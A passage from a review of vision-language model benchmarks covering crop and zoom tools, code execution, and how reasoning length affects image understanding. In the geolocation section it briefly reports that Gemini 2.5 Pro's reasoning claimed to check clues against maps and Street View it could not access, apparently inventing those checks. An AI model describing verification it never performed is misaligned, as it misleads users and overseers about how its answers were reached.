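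In a separate experiment, published as a cookbook (a worked example with code for developers), Anthropic built a zoom tool that takes the coordinates of an image region and returns that region enlarged to fill the permitted image size. 0dev's summary of the experiment, *Zoom Tool Dramatically Boosts Vision Model Accuracy on Chartography Benchmark*, reports that the tool raised accuracy on a public chart-reading benchmark from 29% to 73% for Fable 5 and from 13% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5.

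Zooming alone raised Fable 5's score by about 44 points, close to the 47.6 points it gained from cropping and the container together in the system card. The two experiments evidently used different settings, because Fable 5 scored 29% without tools in one and 36.6% in the other, so the gain can't be divided precisely between zooming and code. But seeing the chart enlarged seems to account for most of it, and measuring the chart with code seems to add less than one might expect for a task about reading exact values. Anthropic's advice to developers is compatible with this. The company recommends a container with image-processing libraries for the full benefit and says that a cropping tool alone also helps.

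The zoom may have helped without supplying lost detail, although 0dev presents the tool as a way around limits on resolution. In the cookbook, Anthropic first shrinks the image to the size that Claude would receive, so that the model's coordinates match the developer's copy. If the tool then crops from that smaller copy, as the description implies, the enlarged view contains no pixels that the model hadn't already received. The improvement would then come from spreading the same pixels over more tokens. Ge and colleagues found that this effect explained most successful zooms in open models.

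The cookbook also points to a reason a with-tools score can be too low. A long turn can stop before the model has finished, and the surrounding program has to detect this and let the model continue. If it doesn't, the evaluator may record a wrong answer for a model that was still working.

### Google's smaller gain

Doshi reported a much smaller gain from code execution for Gemini 3 Flash, 5 to 10% over the same model without the tool.

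The 5% to 10% figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. A model that scores 60% without code would reach 65% to 70% in the first case and 63% to 66% in the second. Either way, the gain is far smaller than Claude's on Chartography and larger than Fable 5.1's on GDP.pdf.

This doesn't show that Claude makes better use of tools than Gemini, because the companies used different tests and toolkits. Chartography also favours tools especially strongly, because its images are dense and its answers depend on small details. Many vision benchmarks also include questions about large, obvious objects, where cropping helps little. A single model's gains can range from nothing on documents to 44 points on charts, so an average gain over many benchmarks mostly reflects which ones are included.

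Neither company's results provide much evidence about photographs, because the test images were charts and pictures of CAD models, which are clean, computer-generated images with straight axes and exact geometry. A program can find the pixel row of a gridline more easily than it can measure a building photographed at an angle, through rain and behind a tree.

### Higher scores without tools

By November 2026, models without tools were reading these charts much better. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas of improvement. The comparison table on Anthropic's product page gives these Chartography scores, all without tools and at each model's highest available effort:

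| Model | Chartography without tools |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% |

Fable 5.1's score here is 2.2 points higher than in its own system card, which suggests how much results can shift between two rounds of testing. Fable 5.2's 28.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 is much too large for such a shift to explain. In ten weeks, Anthropic's models without tools closed more than two-thirds of the gap to the 86.2% that Fable 5.1 had reached with tools.

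Fable 5.2 may have a better encoder than Fable 5.1, or may reason better about the image tokens it gets. It probably doesn't receive more pixels, because Anthropic's published limit on image size hasn't changed since Claude 4.7. Much of the necessary detail was already in the image that Fable 5.1 received, and a better model could use it without zooming in, so the September gain from tools was too high an estimate of how much of the charts was out of reach without them.

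Another possible explanation is that the test was in the later models' training data, since Surge AI has published the tasks and the acceptable answers. The scores don't show that this happened, and either explanation could account for models from three companies improving to a similar level. Testing the models on new charts of the same types would help to settle the question.

Tools may still help the newer models, since Fable 5.1 with tools scored 12.8 points more than Fable 5.2 without them. But Fable 5.2 already scores 73.4% without tools, so tools can add at most 26.6 points. The gain from tools on this test must therefore have shrunk by well over a third between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

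## Independent benchmarks of searching and manipulating images

Academic groups and data companies have built benchmarks with more varied images than Anthropic's tests, including many photographs. Their questions are meant to require more than one look at the image. The simplest way to do this is to ask about a tiny detail in a large image.

### Small targets in large images

V* (2023) has 191 questions about small details in images that average 4 million pixels. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) introduced HR-Bench, which uses 8K images of about 39 million pixels. The 28 models in HR-Bench's original evaluation scored far below people, and shrinking the images removed a lot of visual information.

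Models have since nearly mastered both tests. *VisualNeedle*, which Tencent researchers released in May 2026, also tested nine recent models with a crop tool on the two older tests. The models scored 92% to 97% on V* and 84% to 95% on HR-Bench, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

High scores on V* are also weak evidence that a model crops well. When the testers replaced every crop with a black rectangle, the models still answered 76% to 87% of the V* questions correctly. They had received the whole image at the start, which was evidently enough for most questions. Real crops raised scores by 5 to 21 points. Results with black crops varied more on HR-Bench, where three models scored below 40% and three others stayed above 80%.

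### VisualNeedle's crowded scenes

VisualNeedle's images are street scenes, scanned documents, shop shelves, bookcases and maps, chosen more for clutter than for resolution. They average 7.5 million pixels, a fifth as many as HR-Bench's, but a segmentation program splits them into an average of 352 regions, compared with 141 for HR-Bench's. Curators searched each image at full resolution for a "needle", such as the lettering on a distant sign. They then wrote a question whose answer should not be clear from the wording or from a glance at the whole image. One question asks for the sixth book on the shelf below a particular title. Other team members checked that each question had only one answer and that it was legible up close.

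Half of the 300 targets fill less than 0.1% of the image. In an image of average size, that is at most the area of a square 86 pixels on a side.

The nine models reasoned before answering, both with and without the crop tool. The table below gives accuracy averaged over three runs, and its last column gives the share of runs in which at least one crop contained the whole target.

| Model | No tools (%) | Crop tool (%) | Tool gain | Target in a crop (%) |
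|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 56.0 | 39.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1 | 48.0 | 32.9 | 67.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 13.1 | 36.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17.9 | 31.8 | 13.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 16.9 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 17.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0 | 22.1 | 7.1 | 43.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.8 | 19.3 | 8.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3 | 11.4 | 3.1 | 20.3 |

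Without tools, the models score within 10 points of each other, but with a crop tool their scores are spread over 45 points. A test without tools would therefore have missed most of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

GPT-5.4 produced a crop containing the target about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it answered far fewer questions correctly. When it captured the target, it took 2.2 crops on average to do so and then requested almost ten more. The measure is generous, because a crop covering a quarter of the picture counts even if its lettering is too small to read. Even so, GPT-5.4's main difficulty seems to come after it has found roughly the right place.

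The crop tool helped most with reading text, where the average gain was 26.6 points, and least with naming colours, where it was 12.0. This fits the earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that correcting failures requires new pixels more often when they involve text than when they involve objects.

The scores are probably a little high. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded any answer that didn't match the key exactly, and when people rechecked 1,800 answers, average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 44.1%. There was no clear sign that Gemini graded its own answers more leniently. The questions are also hard for people, even though they could zoom freely and take up to five minutes. The majority answer of three people was right 63% of the time, and for a quarter of the questions none of the three was right. The answer key may be wrong for some of those questions.

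### Replacing the crops, and adding more tools

To find out whether the gains came from the pixels in the crops, the testers let two models request crops as usual but changed what came back:

| What the tool returned | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The requested crop | 31.2 | 56.0 |
| A random crop | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| A random crop without the target | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| The requested crop as a coarse mosaic | 12.7 | 17.3 |
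| The requested crop, blurred | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| A black rectangle | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| No tool available | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Without the fine detail, nearly all of the gain disappeared. So on this benchmark, the models did use what they saw in the crops, and calling a tool did not help by itself.

Random crops raised both models about 9 points above their scores without tools, which is a quarter of Gemini's gain with tools but more than half of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 scored only 7.5 points higher when it chose the crops itself than it did with random ones. It normally uses about 11 crops per question, which would give random crops many chances to include the target.

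In another experiment, the testers added about 30 operations from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, including rotation, noise removal, edge detection and drawing. All three models in this experiment did worse than with cropping alone:

| Model | Crop only (%) | Crop and OpenCV tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0 | 42.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.0 | 31.0 |

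These are single runs, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop is weak evidence, but Doubao's drop is several times its usual variation between runs. The drops probably occurred because edge detection adds little to a legible crop of a shop sign, and a long list of tools gives the model more chances to use ones that don't help.

Two models trained specifically for visual search did no better. With tools, DeepEyes fell from 9.00% to 7.67% and ACTIVE-o3 rose from 6.00% to 8.33%. On 300 questions, these are net changes of four and seven answers, too few to show that the tools affected either model's accuracy. The low scores partly reflect the models' small size, about 7 billion parameters each. But their reinforcement learning in cropping evidently didn't carry over to scenes this dense.

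### Tasks that need more than a crop

Extra operations didn't help on VisualNeedle because its images are already upright and well lit. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,215 questions of 13 types for *TIR-Bench* that call for operations other than cropping, such as rotating an image, brightening it or drawing lines on it.

They tested o3 and o4-mini with and without a code interpreter. The scores of these retired models are now history, but they are still useful for comparing kinds of task. For o3 they were:

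| Task | No code (%) | Code (%) | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding odd characters among near-identical ones | 4.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Reading rotated text | 8.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 |
| Judging how far an image is rotated | 33.3 | 77.3 | 44.0 |
| Symbolic reasoning, such as counting a polygon's edges | 34.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 24.2 | 50.0 | 25.8 |
| Questions about colour | 36.0 | 55.0 | 19.0 |
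| Low-light images | 28.0 | 42.0 | 14.0 |
| Mazes | 29.2 | 42.5 | 13.3 |
| Visual search | 47.5 | 57.5 | 10.0 |
| Jigsaws | 10.8 | 16.4 | 5.6 |
| Reading instruments | 17.5 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
| Spotting differences | 37.2 | 41.0 | 3.8 |
| Share of the image an object fills | 34.2 | 31.7 | −2.5 |
| All | 26.9 | 46.0 | 19.1 |

Visual search, the skill that V* and HR-Bench test, gained only 10 points. The largest gains came on tasks that a short program can mostly solve, by rotating the image or comparing characters pixel by pixel. Rotation corrects a weakness that *Thinking with Programming Vision* found even in leading models, which do markedly worse when an image's orientation changes.

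For the tasks at the bottom of the table, the obvious program was unavailable or didn't work. To measure how much of a picture a dog fills, a program first has to outline the dog, and o3 had no segmentation model to do this. In one jigsaw, o3 spent nearly 55 rounds trying to match pieces by eye, then compared their edges, and finally wrote a program that found the solution after more than 36,000 attempts. Each task has only 50 to 120 questions, so the gains of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance.

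*VTC-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to longer chains of OpenCV operations. Its 680 questions involve 3,428 tool calls, about five per question, and cover material including charts, geometry and badly exposed or blurred scenes.

### Badly taken photographs

The puzzles in TIR-Bench are very different from what most people ask a chatbot. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, with 1,204 tasks closer to everyday and professional requests. The evidence may be sideways, underexposed or at the edge of the frame, and the prompt doesn't mention which tool to use. In one task, the user provides a photo of a menu and asks the price of a gluten-free 14-inch pizza with particular toppings. The model has to find the price of a one-topping pizza ($13) in one part of the menu and the charge for the crust ($3) in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the image tool, misread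 the first price as $14 and answered $17.

In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, each task has a list of weighted conditions, and a response passes only if it meets every critical one. Models can use six tools, including image processing, ordinary Python and web search. In 2025 the best of 16 models, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, passed 18.7% of tasks. The score is low partly because the benchmark includes only tasks that at least two of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed.

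Newer models do much better. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 44.8%, GPT-5.4 at 29.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 27.5%. All these models had the tools, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how much of the progress comes from using them.

Guo and colleagues tested the 2025 models with and without the same set of tools. GPT-5's pass rate dropped by 11–14% when it lost its tools or worked under a weaker system prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.7% without tools. If the GPT-5 figures are percentage points, the model lost most of its 17% pass rate. If they are relative changes, it lost only about 2 points.

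Sources disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary photographs. Scale AI, which built VisualToolBench, describes its images as realistic. *AgentVista* (2026) objects that the benchmark processes its images beforehand to suit particular operations, so models aren't working on natural scenes. If someone has turned a photo upside down to make rotation necessary, the gain from rotating it shows that the model can use the tool, but not how often users would need it to.

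### A second model that does the searching

In all the tests described so far, one model both reasons and decides where to look. *InSight-o3* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides these tasks between two models. Its benchmark, O3-Bench, has 345 multiple-choice questions about 204 dense charts and maps, and most answers depend on several parts of the image. A map question might require finding a symbol in the legend and then the nearest building of that type.

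A model with a crop tool has to supply the coordinates, and its failed crops stay in its context while it reasons. In InSight-o3, the reasoning model instead describes the region it needs in words, such as "the chart of the company's revenue over the past decade". A separate search model, based on the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, locates the region, can check its choice with a crop, and returns the result to the reasoning model.

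On O3-Bench, GPT-5-mini scored 39.0% alone, 47.5% when it could call an untrained search model, and 61.5% when that model was trained. Adding the search model thus raised the score by 8.5 points, and training it added another 14. But the untrained search model lowered GPT-4o's score on VisualProbe-Hard, another search benchmark, from 26.4% to 15.4%.

The main comparison doesn't include GPT-5-mini with a crop tool of its own, so it can't show that two models work better than one model with a tool. Some of the gain also comes from resolution. OpenAI's service shrank these images to roughly 1,280 by 1,280 pixels before GPT-5-mini received them. Li, Yao and colleagues tried two limits on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a searcher trained to work with it:

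| Largest image Gemini received | Alone (%) | With the searcher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 × 1,280 | 49.8 | 61.1 |
| 3,500 × 3,500 | 60.4 | 68.3 |

Sending Gemini a larger image helped almost as much as giving it the searcher. The two benefits overlap, as the theory of lost detail predicts, but the searcher still added 7.9 points with the larger image. A better model can also make up much of the difference without a searcher. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored 60.4% on O3-Bench this way, close to GPT-5-mini's score with a searcher.

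### Where the benchmarks agree

Models that rarely use tools gain little from them, but beyond a certain point extra calls don't help. On VisualNeedle, Qwen3-VL made 1.6 crops per question and hardly improved. GPT-5.4 made 11 but improved less than half as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made fewer than four. On VisualToolBench, models that called tools more often generally passed more tasks, but Scale AI points out that o3 made over 50% more calls than GPT-5 and did worse.

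Results across the benchmarks also show that models still fail mainly because they misperceive images, even when they have tools. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of three models on VisualToolBench and attributed 72% to 82% of them to misperceiving the image, 9% to 12% to faulty reasoning, and less than 6% to arithmetic.

### Tracing, counting and geometry

Cropping is least suited to questions whose evidence is spread across the whole picture. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, wrote 85 such questions of 17 types, including counting separate fields in an aerial photo and following one rope through a tangle. A program draws each puzzle, which fixes the correct answer, and an image generator then redraws it as a realistic scene. People averaged 96%, so the redrawing evidently didn't change the answers.

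Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 10.6%. When the models worked as coding agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs, GPT-5.5 reached 37.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 2.4% to 24.7%, and Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. Fable 5's gain of 47 points is about the same as its gain on Anthropic's chart test. The model was also slow and expensive, at 14 minutes and $7.63 per question.

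The agents did best at matching and comparing shapes, answering 43% to 66% of the questions correctly. On the 25 questions about following a path, GPT-5.5 got one right, Opus 4.8 three and Fable 5 ten. No agent counted any set of tangled loops correctly.

This qualifies the prediction that code should help with counting and finding paths. In OpenAI's demonstration, o3 solved a maze of clean black lines by running a standard search algorithm. In one of the realistic mazes, made of hedges, Claude's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and found a route through it. Claude had drawn the route over the picture, where a person would have spotted the mistake at once, but submitted the answer anyway. The search algorithm works equally well in both cases, but the outcome also depends on how easily a program can separate walls from corridors and whether the model notices when it has failed.

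Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, which reported hands-on tests from June 2026, similarly rated the geometric reasoning of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 as on a level with young children's. Both models still consistently solved many image problems that had defeated the previous year's best models, while Google's Gemini models did not. Gemini outperformed slightly older OpenAI models on VisualNeedle, so a model that is good at finding small things need not be good at other visual tasks.

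Understanding AI suggests that superhuman performance on such tasks may require a new architecture. Fable 5.2 later made progress on charts without tools, and Anthropic has announced no change of architecture, which is a reason for caution about this suggestion. But better chart reading is only weak evidence that the newer models can trace a tangled rope, because a rope has no axes or labels to reason from.

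## Experiments that lengthen reasoning without a new look

In most of the tests described so far, models reasoned at length whether or not they had tools, so the scores can't show what the reasoning contributed. Other experiments isolate its effect by giving one model the same image and question, withholding tools, and changing only how much the model writes before answering. They test the prediction that reasoning alone helps mainly with problems that take several steps.

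### Ways to change the length of reasoning

The simplest method is to change the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its steps, while a comparison prompt asks for the answer alone. Many newer models have a thinking mode that researchers can switch off, or several effort levels they can choose from. Open models allow more direct control. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens and made models continue by adding the word "Wait". They also used a method called steering, in which they averaged a model's internal activations over long pieces of reasoning, subtracted the average over short ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at every layer. A positive multiple lengthened the reasoning and a negative one shortened it.

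All of these methods can change more than the length of the reasoning. A model that seems to answer immediately may still reason first. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), an experiment on counting, Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer at low effort, although the prompt asked for only the answer. A new prompt can also disrupt a model's output. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model GThinker lost 23 points of accuracy when told to answer directly, largely because it produced malformed text.

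Comparing a model's long and short answers when the length of its reasoning isn't controlled is even less reliable, because models tend to reason longer on hard questions. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports longer reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones on reasoning benchmarks, but the length may not have caused the errors. On perception benchmarks, length and accuracy had no clear relation.

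### Counting, locating and judging shapes

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares many kinds of question. Most of the questions in its benchmark, BedBench, concern an object made of 10 to 15 blocks, which the model sees from two opposite sides. Twelve open models answered 100 to 300 questions of each of 13 types, five times over, with thinking off and with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking. These are the average scores on seven of the types:

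| Question | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How many different colours are there? | 27.1 | 41.0 |
| Does the object fit in a given box? | 58.8 | 72.6 |
| Is any column taller than a given height? | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| How many blocks are there of each colour? | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Which flat projection is wrong? | 43.1 | 41.8 |
| How many floors are visible? | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| How many blocks are there in total? | 29.2 | 20.2 |

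Over all 13 types, thinking raised accuracy by just 0.9 points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, also answered three of the question types at four reasoning budgets. Their average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Question | No thinking | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of colours | 49.0 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
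| Wrong projection | 51.5 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Total blocks | 37.4 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |

A model can list colours in words and check them one at a time. To count all the blocks, it has to match the blocks in one view to those in the other, and an error in matching them affects the rest of the count.

The thinking mode also came with a different prompt, which split each task into steps, so the first jump in the table mixes the effects of prompt and length. The models also often hit the token limit before finishing, but quadrupling the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 didn't restore the lost accuracy on total blocks. Cutting the reasoning short was therefore probably not the main cause.

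The researchers also read 65 samples of reasoning, including some from commercial models. Of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the image. The open models often repeated earlier steps without correcting the misreading. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these samples are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

Reasoning can help even with simple counting, since counting more than a handful of objects takes several steps. In *Give the Model a Finger*, switching thinking off lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on arrays of dots by 9.4 points and reduced its reliable counting range from 7 dots to 2. Gemini Flash-Lite's overall accuracy stayed the same, but its reliable range fell from 7 to 4.

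Longer reasoning seems to help less with finding small details. Kancheti and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.1% on V* when it answered directly and 76.3% when it wrote out its steps. *Chartography* (2026) reports that higher reasoning effort raised scores on charts by a median of 4.5 points across twelve models, though models that misread a value often kept the error through longer reasoning.

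### Problems that need several deductions

The clearest gains from longer reasoning come on questions that require a model to connect several observations. *PerceptionComp* (2026) tests models on such questions about videos. A model may have to identify a person, find when something happened and then check a further condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate each time its reasoning budget doubled, from 1,024 tokens to 8,192. *MMR-Life* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over several everyday images, compares 14 models and finds that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of response length. On such a curve, going from 500 to 1,000 tokens would raise accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

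The MMR-Life curve compares different models, and those that write more may also be better in other ways. MMR-Life also varied the reasoning budget within individual models, and more reasoning didn't help with inductive questions, which ask for a general pattern behind several examples.

Many benchmark questions need no written reasoning, which makes the average effect of longer reasoning smaller. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without its reasoning stage.

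Some problems require many steps but are hard to put into words. Zhang and colleagues designed their puzzles of tangled ropes and mazes so that a short description always leaves out something the answer depends on. GPT-5.5 gave two correct answers out of 85 with no reasoning and nine at the highest effort. Claude Fable 5 did not improve, even though its highest effort level cost 31 times as much as its lowest. To trace a path by reasoning, a model has to record its position accurately at each step, but a description like "the rope bends left near the middle" could fit several places in a tangle.

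### Drifting from the image and inventing details

Liu and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes a model rely less on the image. They built RH-Bench, with 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test perception, and used it alongside existing benchmarks. When they steered five open models towards longer or shorter reasoning, accuracy usually rose and then fell. Accuracy on perception peaked early, within a range of 0 to 300 tokens, while mathematics with pictures benefited from longer reasoning, within a range of 0 to 600 tokens. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of question.

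Steering changes a model's internal activations, so it could also harm perception in ways unrelated to reasoning length. But Liu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with their other two methods, which makes the pattern more credible. All the models were variants of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also found that the share of attention on visual tokens fell as reasoning grew longer. Part of such a fall occurs simply because longer reasoning adds text tokens, which take up some of the attention. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 91% of it. After another 900 tokens of reasoning, the image would get 50%, though the model could still use every part of it. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of the image.

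Tests with blank images give stronger evidence that models invent visual details. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one and added "Cannot determine from the image" to the possible answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when answering directly, but only 43% of the time when it wrote out its steps. Most of the models trained to reason did worse, and GThinker chose it less than 6% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL gave coordinates for a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image.

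With the real images, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by an average of 3% on 13 spatial benchmarks. Six of the eight models trained specifically for visual reasoning did better when told to skip it, though by less than 2 points each.

### Why a written sentence can override the picture

In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the harm comes from the extra tokens, from losing track of the image, or from what the model writes. On 2,850 spatial questions, short written reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Neutral filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn, changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. These results make Liu and colleagues' explanation unlikely for short reasoning (up to 512 tokens), though attention might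 still matter when reasoning is longer.

Zhang then kept each model's written reasoning, without its concluding sentence, and mirrored the photo, which swaps left and right and so reverses the correct answer. The effect of the image is

E = P(answer fits the original | original photo) − P(answer fits the original | mirrored photo)

in percentage points. A model that always follows the image scores 100, and one that ignores it scores 0. On 151 photos, seven open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly but 3.4 when they answered after their own fixed reasoning. Following a correct sentence would be sensible, but the models also followed incorrect ones. In 125 cases the last spatial relation they had written was false, and the image never corrected it.

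In a related test with overlapping shapes, Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which a model was right when answering directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the model's last statement about the shapes was false. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, often because the question stated the relation in reverse. For example, a model might correctly write that the circle is in front of the square and then answer "yes" when asked whether the square is in front.

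This fits the earlier reading-aloud experiments, in which transcribing text helped a model and describing purely pictorial evidence in words hurt it. Text can be copied without losing its wording, but a model that writes a sentence about which shape is in front can easily replace a correct impression with a wrong one.

### Whether newer models still do this

Newer commercial models mostly avoid the loss in accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts changed the scores of five GPT models, including three from the GPT-5 family, by between −1.2 and +0.5 points. The GPT-5 models may have reasoned in hidden text even without the step-by-step prompts, which would make the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is.

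Zhang tested six more recent models and found that writing out steps hurt none of them. The models responded differently when a swapped image contradicted their own correct text. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 stuck to their text, as the open models had. Zhang ran the last three with reasoning off, which could explain the difference. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since Qwen3-VL-32B behaved like the smaller open models.

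Better models can still reason from a misread image. The models that kept wrong values when reading charts were from mid-2026, and most of them scored higher with more reasoning effort. For current models, reasoning over a misread image probably wastes tokens but usually doesn't lower the score.

### Prompting models to guess a location

Prompts also affect how well models work out where a photo was taken. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, used private photos that had never been online, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Most came from Europe, and some showed no landmark. Nine models answered under four prompts:

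- **Answer only:** give the place name and nothing else.
- **Written steps:** describe the scene, infer the climate, look for cultural clues and narrow down the place. This is standard chain-of-thought prompting.
- **Silent steps:** the answer-only prompt with "Let's think step by step" added.
- **Thought and action:** alternate between observations and inferences before answering.

The table shows how often each model named the exact place, in percent:

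| Model | Answer only | Written steps | Silent steps | Thought and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 | 63 | 66 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 66 | 63 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 49 | 63 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 41 | 37 | 51 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39 | 39 | 46 | 39 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 27 | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 27 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22 | 27 | 27 | 17 |
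| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 15 | 17 | 12 |

Written steps lowered exact accuracy for six models, raised it for two and left one unchanged. Seven models got worse at naming the country, and none improved. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, fell from 76% to 49%.

Most of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. Di Gisi and colleagues describe a dataset of 100 photos, but all their percentages fit multiples of 1/41, and they mention removing many photos for privacy. If they scored only 41, each photo is worth 2.4 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 66% to 63% amounts to one photo. Gemma's drop in country accuracy would be 11 photos, which is harder to explain by chance.

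The researchers conclude that writing the reasoning out adds "output noise", while reasoning internally helps. The silent-steps prompt is a fairly clean test because it adds one sentence to the answer-only prompt, and it raised five models' scores. But a model can't take extra steps without writing text, visible or hidden, and the researchers didn't report how much hidden reasoning took place. The written-steps prompt also gave the model a different role and set no format for the final answer, and either difference could have affected the scores.

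Plausible clues can mislead a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the palms, the arched building and the evening light to place a photo of Marzamemi, Sicily, in Tyre, Lebanon. With the thought-and-action prompt, it misread a boat's registration number and chose a beach in Crete. For a street in Copenhagen, it answered correctly, but its reasoning described checking clues against maps and Street View. The prompt gave it no such tools, so it probably invented the checks.

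### Detail that reaches the model but goes unused

Mao and colleagues looked for where a model loses detail that survived the first encoding. At different layers, they kept only the visual tokens covering the target, kept only the same number of random tokens, or removed only the target's tokens. Keeping only the target's tokens worked much better than keeping random ones, and sometimes better than using the full image. Removing the target's tokens lowered accuracy, especially in the early and middle layers, however much background remained.

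The Thinking-Once method uses this result without knowing in advance where the target is. It runs the whole image and question through the model to a middle layer, where the model has begun to match words in the question to parts of the image. For each object named in the question, and for the question as a whole, it converts the attention on the visual tokens into shares that add up to 1. It then keeps the smallest set of tokens whose shares total at least a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the largest shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, it keeps those three tokens. It averages the remaining tokens within each cell of a grid and passes these averages on with the kept tokens, so that later layers still get a rough picture of the surroundings. The method encodes the image only once.

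Across five open models, this raised average scores by 3.1 points on V* and by about 3 on the two versions of HR-Bench. On HR-Bench, scores rose more on questions that compare several objects than on questions about one. The surroundings also mattered, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean score over the three tests fell from 79.1% to 75.8% without the grid averages.

These gains show that the model had received some of the detail without using it. The gains were smaller for better models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean rose by 6.6 points, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 2.0. All five models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

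BedBench found a more extreme gap. A small program trained on 800 examples recovered the exact number of blocks of each colour for 65% of objects from the tokens that Qwen3.5-27B's language model receives, while the model itself succeeded for 3%. Thinking barely changed this score across the twelve open models, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably help a model use detail it already receives.

More reasoning is most likely to help when the model can already state the evidence correctly and only has to work through steps it can write down. One way to check whether it can state the evidence is to ask for that before the answer. If the model copies a bus timetable correctly but chooses the wrong connection, more reasoning may fix the mistake. If it misreads a departure time that is legible in the image it received, an enlarged crop or better use of the existing tokens may help. If shrinking the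 image has blurred the digits beyond recovery, the model needs a new view from the original file.

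## Training experiments: where the gain comes from

Small open models often fail to use details they are given. Training can help by teaching a model to crop the right region, or by making it better at reading the whole image so that it needs fewer crops. Either improvement raises the score, so comparing scores before and after training doesn't show which one occurred.

### Learning to crop by trial and error

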